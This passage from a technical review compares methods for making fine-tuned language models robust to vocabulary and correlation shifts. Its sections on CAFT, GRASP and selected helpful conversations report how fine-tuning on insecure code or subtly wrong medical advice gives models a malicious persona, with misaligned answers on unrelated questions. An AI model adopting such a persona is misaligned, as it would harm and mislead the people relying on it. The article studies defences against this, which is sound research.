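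Newer models have gained about as little. Peña and Herbold (*Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, 2026) continued the pretraining of 16 models on 3.3 billion tokens of text that software developers write around their code. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks, such as recognising bug reports. The average score rose from 71.0% to 72.9%, mostly because of models that started out weak. The two Llama 3.2 models gained nothing. Across two training budgets, only two comparisons were consistent enough over the tasks to be conclusive.

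*Climate-ModernBERT* (Yu, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain on nine climate tasks, from an average F1 of 73.5 to 76.3. This result comes from the best of 21 versions, so it probably overstates the gain. The seven versions fully trained on one or more kinds of climate text gained between 0.6 and 1.2 points. Scores on some tasks also fell. For example, after training on all three kinds of text, the score for recognising climate commitments dropped from 65.9 to 59.5.

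None of these experiments fully tests for vocabulary shift, because the fine-tuning examples came from the same domain as the test examples. They show how much knowing a domain's language helps a model that also gets labelled examples in that language. This knowledge might help more if a model were fine-tuned only on American reviews and then used on British ones, since it would have no labelled British examples to learn from.

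Extra pretraining can also make a model worse at other things. In Peña and Herbold's tests of general language ability, the average score didn't change, but ModernBERT large lost 5.6 points after 3.3 billion tokens. At 2.9 billion tokens, it was still 1.1 points ahead of the original model. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) reports no loss on general text after 400 million tokens of company filings. A common precaution is to mix in some general text, which worked better than specialised text alone for the small models in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025).

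### Reworded examples and new tokens

Developers can also reword the fine-tuning examples and give each new version its original label. If the training reviews call the soup "delicious", "scrummy" and "proper lovely", a rule based on any one of these phrases fits fewer examples than a rule based on their shared meaning.

The evidence on which training changes help with which shift is mostly indirect. The code models that Hajipour and colleagues trained with LoRA recovered most of their score once a small share of the training data contained the missing keyword. Chen and colleagues' model lost only 8 points on rephrased causal problems after training on problems with variables named in several ways. A direct test would add paraphrases of the same examples to the training data, but neither result comes from such a test.

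A third option is to change the model's token list. *AdaptiVocab* (Nakash, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) replaced 10,000 of the roughly 32,000 tokens of Mistral 7B with combinations of two or three existing tokens, such as "quantum mechanics", that are common in the new domain. The program scores each combination by multiplying its frequency by the number of tokens in it. It adds the highest-scoring one, lowers the scores of combinations that overlap with it, and repeats.

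Each new token needs a starting representation, which is a weighted average of its parts. For reading, part *i* has the weight

w_i = e^(2i) / Σ e^(2j), with the sum over all parts *j*,

so the second part of a two-part token counts for 88%. This makes sense because the next word has to follow on from the end of the phrase. For writing, the exponents are negative and the first part counts for 88%. Nakash and colleagues then trained the token representations and the first and last layers for four hours on one GPU.

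The new tokens shortened Mistral's input texts by 23% to 28%, which saves memory and time, but they didn't make the model more accurate. The original model correctly answered 58% of multiple-choice questions about three specialised subjects. After training on texts about these subjects, it scored 64% with its old tokens and 62% with the new ones. With the new tokens but without that training, it scored 40%. AdaptiVocab therefore helps more with saving computing time than with vocabulary shift.

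### Why a shortcut survives new words

None of these methods weakens the link between food and praise. If a developer adds a paraphrase of each of 1,000 restaurant reviews, 45% of the resulting 2,000 still praise food and 5% still praise service. Unlabelled text and a new token list contain no labels, so they can't supply counterexamples either.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, give a more general reason. They consider a simple classifier that computes a score *w* · *x* from a text's features. Each training step adds multiples of the training examples to *w*, so training can't change *w* in a direction in which the examples don't vary. If training continues until the error reaches its minimum, the final weights are

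ŵ = w* + w⊥,

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data and w⊥ is the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to every training example. Pretraining, which provides the starting weights, can therefore affect how the classifier treats features that fine-tuning never involved, such as new slang. It has no lasting effect on features that varied in the fine-tuning data, such as the topic.

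A shortcut with no counterexamples in the training data is an exception. Such data don't separate topic from sentiment, so the starting weights help determine which one the classifier relies on.

Experiments with images fit this theory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave photographs a tint that predicted the label and then changed the correlation. Pretrained models did hardly better than expected for models trained from scratch with the same accuracy on data like the training data. Pretraining did help when the photographs were upside down or had a tint absent from training. On ImageNet-V2, none of 55 pretrained models beat its expected accuracy by more than 1.8 points. This agrees with the estimate in *OoD-Bench* that the shift to those photographs is almost entirely a correlation shift.

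The formula is exact only for a classifier with fixed features. Large language models learned more than small ones from the rare exceptions to the word-overlap rule in MultiNLI. Better pretraining may therefore help a model learn from the counterexamples in its fine-tuning data, although pretraining can't add more of them.

### Rebalancing and counterfactual examples

The most direct remedy for semantic shift is to remove the correlation from the fine-tuning data. Rebalancing does this by giving each example a weight. If *c* is the shortcut concept, the weight is

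P(c) · P(y) / P(c, y).

In the restaurant data, reviews that fit the link between topic and sentiment get a weight of 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56, and the exceptions get 0.25/0.05 = 5. Topic then no longer predicts the label, but a few heavily weighted reviews have a large influence on training. With these weights, 1,000 reviews have an effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², of only about 360. If the data contain no exceptions, reweighting can't remove the link.

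Counterfactual examples can fill that gap. Suppose an editor copies each of the 1,000 reviews, reversing its sentiment but keeping its topic. The 450 reviews that praise food yield 450 complaints about food, and the combined data contain 500 reviews of each of the four types. Murray and colleagues similarly reduced Tülu 3's false denials by retraining it with added questions about real inventions. Both methods require someone to identify the shortcut, and balancing several shortcuts at once soon becomes impractical, as it did with the logic problems.

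The corrected dataset can be small if pretraining has prepared the model for varied inputs. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments, an image model learned to recognise hair colour from only 64 examples chosen to avoid a bias. It was more robust than a model fine-tuned on all of CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs.

For a chatbot, developers can mix ordinary helpful conversations into the fine-tuning data, so that the unwanted behaviour no longer appears in every example. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared this with other defences. Randomly chosen conversations had a mediocre effect and made some answers incoherent. They got better results by choosing conversations with a high value of

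(L_mis − L_orig) / (L_orig + ε),

where L_mis measures how badly deliberately misaligned models predict the helpful answer, L_orig measures the same for the original model, and ε is a small constant that keeps chance variation from dominating the ranking. They also left out refusals, which had made the model's answers to general questions less coherent.

The other defences had clearer drawbacks. A penalty for departing from the original model's outputs prevented the wider misbehaviour but interfered with the model's learning of an invented kind of arithmetic. Inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that it was an evil assistant, worked well for a model with 32 billion parameters but less well for one with 7 billion.

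### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Nobody can rebalance data for a shortcut they can't find in the examples. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), introduced in 2025, instead removes an unwanted concept from the model's activations during training. It relies on the observation that a concept often corresponds to a direction in those activations. Researchers look for candidate directions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, or with a sparse autoencoder, and decide which ones stand for the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, they then replace the activation *h* with

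h − (h · d) d,

where *d* is the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1. Later layers don't receive that part of the activation, so the model has to learn the task without it.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to removing the direction for an unwanted concept. First, someone must recognise the concept beforehand, but problems can be unexpected, as emergent misalignment was to the people who discovered it. Second, removing the direction also prevents the model from using it legitimately.

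### GRASP

Their own method, GRASP, rests on a causal account of emergent misalignment. The people who compiled the insecure-code data asked for code with hidden flaws, as if from a malicious programmer. This intention was a common cause of two things in every example, the task of writing insecure code and the malicious persona. If *p* stands for a persona, the model gives the answer *y* to the prompt *x* with probability

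P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, p) · P(p | x), with the sum over all personas.

Fine-tuning raises P(p | x) for the malicious persona on every kind of prompt, including prompts unrelated to code. The educational control data had the same task but a different persona. In the two-factor model, the increase in P(p | x) is a semantic shift, because task and persona are concepts that always appear together in the fine-tuning data but not in ordinary use.

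GRASP has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way with LoRA. This gives an update ΔW for each weight matrix.
2. Compute the top singular vectors *u* and *v* of each ΔW. They describe the strongest single pattern in the update, in which an input along *v* produces an output along *u*. Keep these vectors and discard the fine-tuned model.
3. Fine-tune the original model again. At every step, replace each matrix's gradient *g* with *g* − ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩ *uv*ᵀ, where the angle brackets mean multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results.

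The second round of training can barely strengthen the pattern, but any use the model already made of it remains. The block is imperfect because the optimiser adjusts the gradients before applying them. In one experiment, the average share of the update along the pattern fell from 0.718 to 0.015.

Three assumptions connect the strongest pattern to the persona. First, every example pushes the weights towards the persona in the same direction, though not equally hard. Second, the task is varied enough to spread its effect over many directions. Third, the persona is so unexpected for the original model that it produces larger gradients than the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, in this case,

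|u · u_S| · |v · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2m / (a√r) − (a term that shrinks with more examples),

where u_S and v_S are the persona's true directions, *a* is the average strength of its gradient, *m* is the strength of the task's average gradient, and *r* is the number of directions over which the task spreads. With *a* = 4*m* and *r* = 25, the right side is about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match.

If the assumptions fail, GRASP could make the restaurant classifier learn the wrong pattern. Suppose the classifier represents a review only by sentiment and topic, and the first fine-tune runs long enough for the exceptions to move all the weight to sentiment. Sentiment would then be the strongest pattern, so GRASP would block it in the second fine-tune, and the classifier could learn only that food means praise. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the pattern before removing it, and they chose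 three datasets for which the assumptions were plausible.

In the first test, a coding model with 32 billion parameters learned to write insecure code and then answered eight unrelated questions 100 times each.

| Training | Misaligned, without incoherent answers | Misaligned, all answers | Insecure code when tested on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | | 84.8% |
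| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | | 87.3% |
| GRASP, two passes over the data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

This is a strong result, though GRASP's lead over both versions of CAFT on the coding task depends on the third pass. Zero misaligned answers out of 800 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. More importantly, these eight questions wouldn't detect misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data, as it does in Dubiński and colleagues' models.

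The other two tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B. In one, the model trained on 7,049 conversations with subtly wrong medical advice. This task is itself a kind of misbehaviour, so success meant continuing to give such advice on medical questions. In the other, the model trained on 3,407 Reddit texts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. The two ablation methods in the table remove from the activations the direction that GRASP found, so they are variants of earlier methods and not CAFT itself.

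| Training | Misaligned answers after medical training | Keeps to the medical training style (0–5) | Political lean after finance training (0 left, 1 right) | Substance of financial advice (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Ablation only during use | 0.3% | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
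| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

GRASP reduced misaligned answers to about a fifth without weakening the medical style. Its advantage over ablation during training was about six answers in 800, which could be due to chance. Ablation applied only during use produced even fewer misaligned answers, but the model also refused 65 of the 800 questions.

GRASP also more than halved the political drift on subjects such as immigration and gun control. The GRASP model's financial advice had more substance than the ordinary fine-tuned model's, but the original model scored far higher than both and had not drifted, so the best choice for this dataset was not to fine-tune. GPT-4o had already labelled the political slant of every text, so GRASP could have been compared with training on rebalanced data, to show whether it improves on that simpler remedy.

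### CAPT

Gui and Ji change the questions instead of the gradients. Their method, causality-aware post-training (CAPT), assumes that the answer depends only on a question's logical structure and that the names in it affect only the text. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini, with two or three worked examples in its prompt, finds the events or categories in a question and replaces each with a numbered placeholder. A program checks the result and repeats the step until the replacements are consistent.
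2. The program assigns a random capital letter to each placeholder. "Every tabby is a cat" might become "Every K is an R".
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on these questions, with or without written reasoning.
4. Each new question goes through the same replacement before the model answers it.

The letters have to be assigned at random. When Gui and Ji used alphabetical order instead, accuracy rose faster at first but ended significantly lower, presumably because the model learned new shortcuts from the letters.

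CAPT acts on both shifts because the fine-tuned model never receives the original names, so unfamiliar names can't confuse it and it can't guess an answer from familiar ones. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B with CAPT and, in brackets, the difference from ordinary fine-tuning. "Full" means 90% of the data.

| Task, output and fine-tuning data | Commonsense | Anti-commonsense | Nonsense |
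|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, answer only, full | 99.25% (−0.75) | 91.5% (+33.5) | 95.5% (+18.25) |
| PrOntoQA, with reasoning, full | 99.5% (−0.5) | 93% (+19) | 96.75% (+13) |
| PrOntoQA, answer only, 100 examples | 89% (−10.75) | 83.75% (+22.25) | 88.75% (+17.5) |
| CLadder, answer only, full | 87.6% (−2.69) | 89.42% (+2.88) | 80.76% (+0.68) |
| CLadder, with reasoning, full | 93.08% (−2.3) | 94.62% (−1.05) | 88.57% (+0.48) |
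| CLadder, with reasoning, 100 examples | 75.96% (+7.98) | 77.98% (+9.13) | 69.43% (+6.73) |

CAPT removed most of the loss on PrOntoQA. On CLadder, it clearly helped when the model had only 100 examples and wrote out its reasoning, but made little difference with the full data. With 200 examples and no written reasoning, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both altered CLadder sets.

Gui and Ji write that CAPT lowers accuracy on commonsense questions by no more than 3%. This is true with the full data, but accuracy fell from 99.75% to 89.00% with 100 PrOntoQA examples and from 100% to 92.75% with 200. Some of the drop occurs because the ordinary model could score well by recalling facts about cats instead of reasoning. Still, a developer whose questions all agree with common sense would get more wrong answers with CAPT.

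The CLadder results also cast doubt on whether the nonsense set differs only in vocabulary. Once letters replace the names, a question about "xvua" should be indistinguishable from one about an alarm. Yet the answer-only model scored 6.84 points lower on nonsense questions than on commonsense ones. Either GPT-4o-mini makes more mistakes with nonsense strings, or the nonsense questions differ from the fine-tuning questions in more than their names. In the second case, as much as two thirds of the ten-point loss after ordinary fine-tuning might not be caused by new words.

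CAPT does harm when the answer depends on information carried by the names it replaces. "The soup was delicious" would become "The K was R", which no model could classify. Using letters would also make a medical question unanswerable if it depends on what a particular drug does, as it would a question that relies on the unstated fact that cats are mammals. Gui and Ji acknowledge that their method may suppress useful context in tasks that require reading comprehension. A developer can check for this by testing whether people can still answer some of the altered questions. Replacing only some of the words might sometimes be enough. "The K was delicious" hides the topic and keeps the sentiment, but to write it the developer must already know that the topic is the shortcut.

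### Training every layer or only the last

Training only a model's final layer leaves its pretrained representations unchanged, so "scrummy" stays as close to "delicious" as it was. Training every layer usually gives better results on familiar data but can disturb those representations. Kumar and colleagues argued in 2022 that this can make a model worse on unfamiliar data, and proposed training the final layer first and the whole model afterwards.

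Later results suggest that this order doesn't remove shortcuts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned some image models fully from the start and others in the order Kumar and colleagues had proposed. With both procedures, pretraining helped on new kinds of image but hardly helped when the correlation between tint and label changed.

Chew and colleagues' experiments with filtered Amazon reviews suggest the same for text. Training only the final classifier reduced the errors caused by shortcut words, but fine-tuning the whole model and then retraining the classifier on unfiltered reviews reduced them further. So giving the final layer better data helped more than keeping the other layers frozen.

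### The methods compared

| Method | Shift addressed | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Vocabulary | Average gains of about 1 to 3 points within the new domain | Much text and computing, and sometimes worse results on other tasks |
| Reworded examples | Vocabulary | Mostly indirect | Wrong labels if rewording changes the meaning |
| AdaptiVocab | Vocabulary, but mainly saves tokens | 23% to 28% shorter input, no gain in accuracy | Four hours on one GPU |
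| Rebalancing | Semantic | 64 unbiased examples beat a large biased set of images | Less usable data; the developer must know the shortcut |
| Counterfactual examples | Semantic | Fewer false denials by Tülu 3 | Editing work and possible new shortcuts |
| Selected helpful conversations | Semantic | Best overall among the defences that Kaczér and colleagues compared | Deliberately misaligned models for choosing the data |
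| CAFT | Semantic | Misaligned answers down from 4.0% to 0.5% or 2.4% | Someone must identify the concept; 7 to 9 points lost on the task |
| GRASP | Semantic | No misaligned answers after insecure code; political drift more than halved | Two rounds of fine-tuning, and a risk of blocking the task itself |
| CAPT | Both | Gains of 13 to 34 points on altered PrOntoQA questions, little on CLadder with full data | A second model for every question; harmful where names matter |
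| Training only the final layer | Both, in part | 77.3% instead of 53.3% on reviews with a shortcut word | 6 points lost on reviews like the training data |
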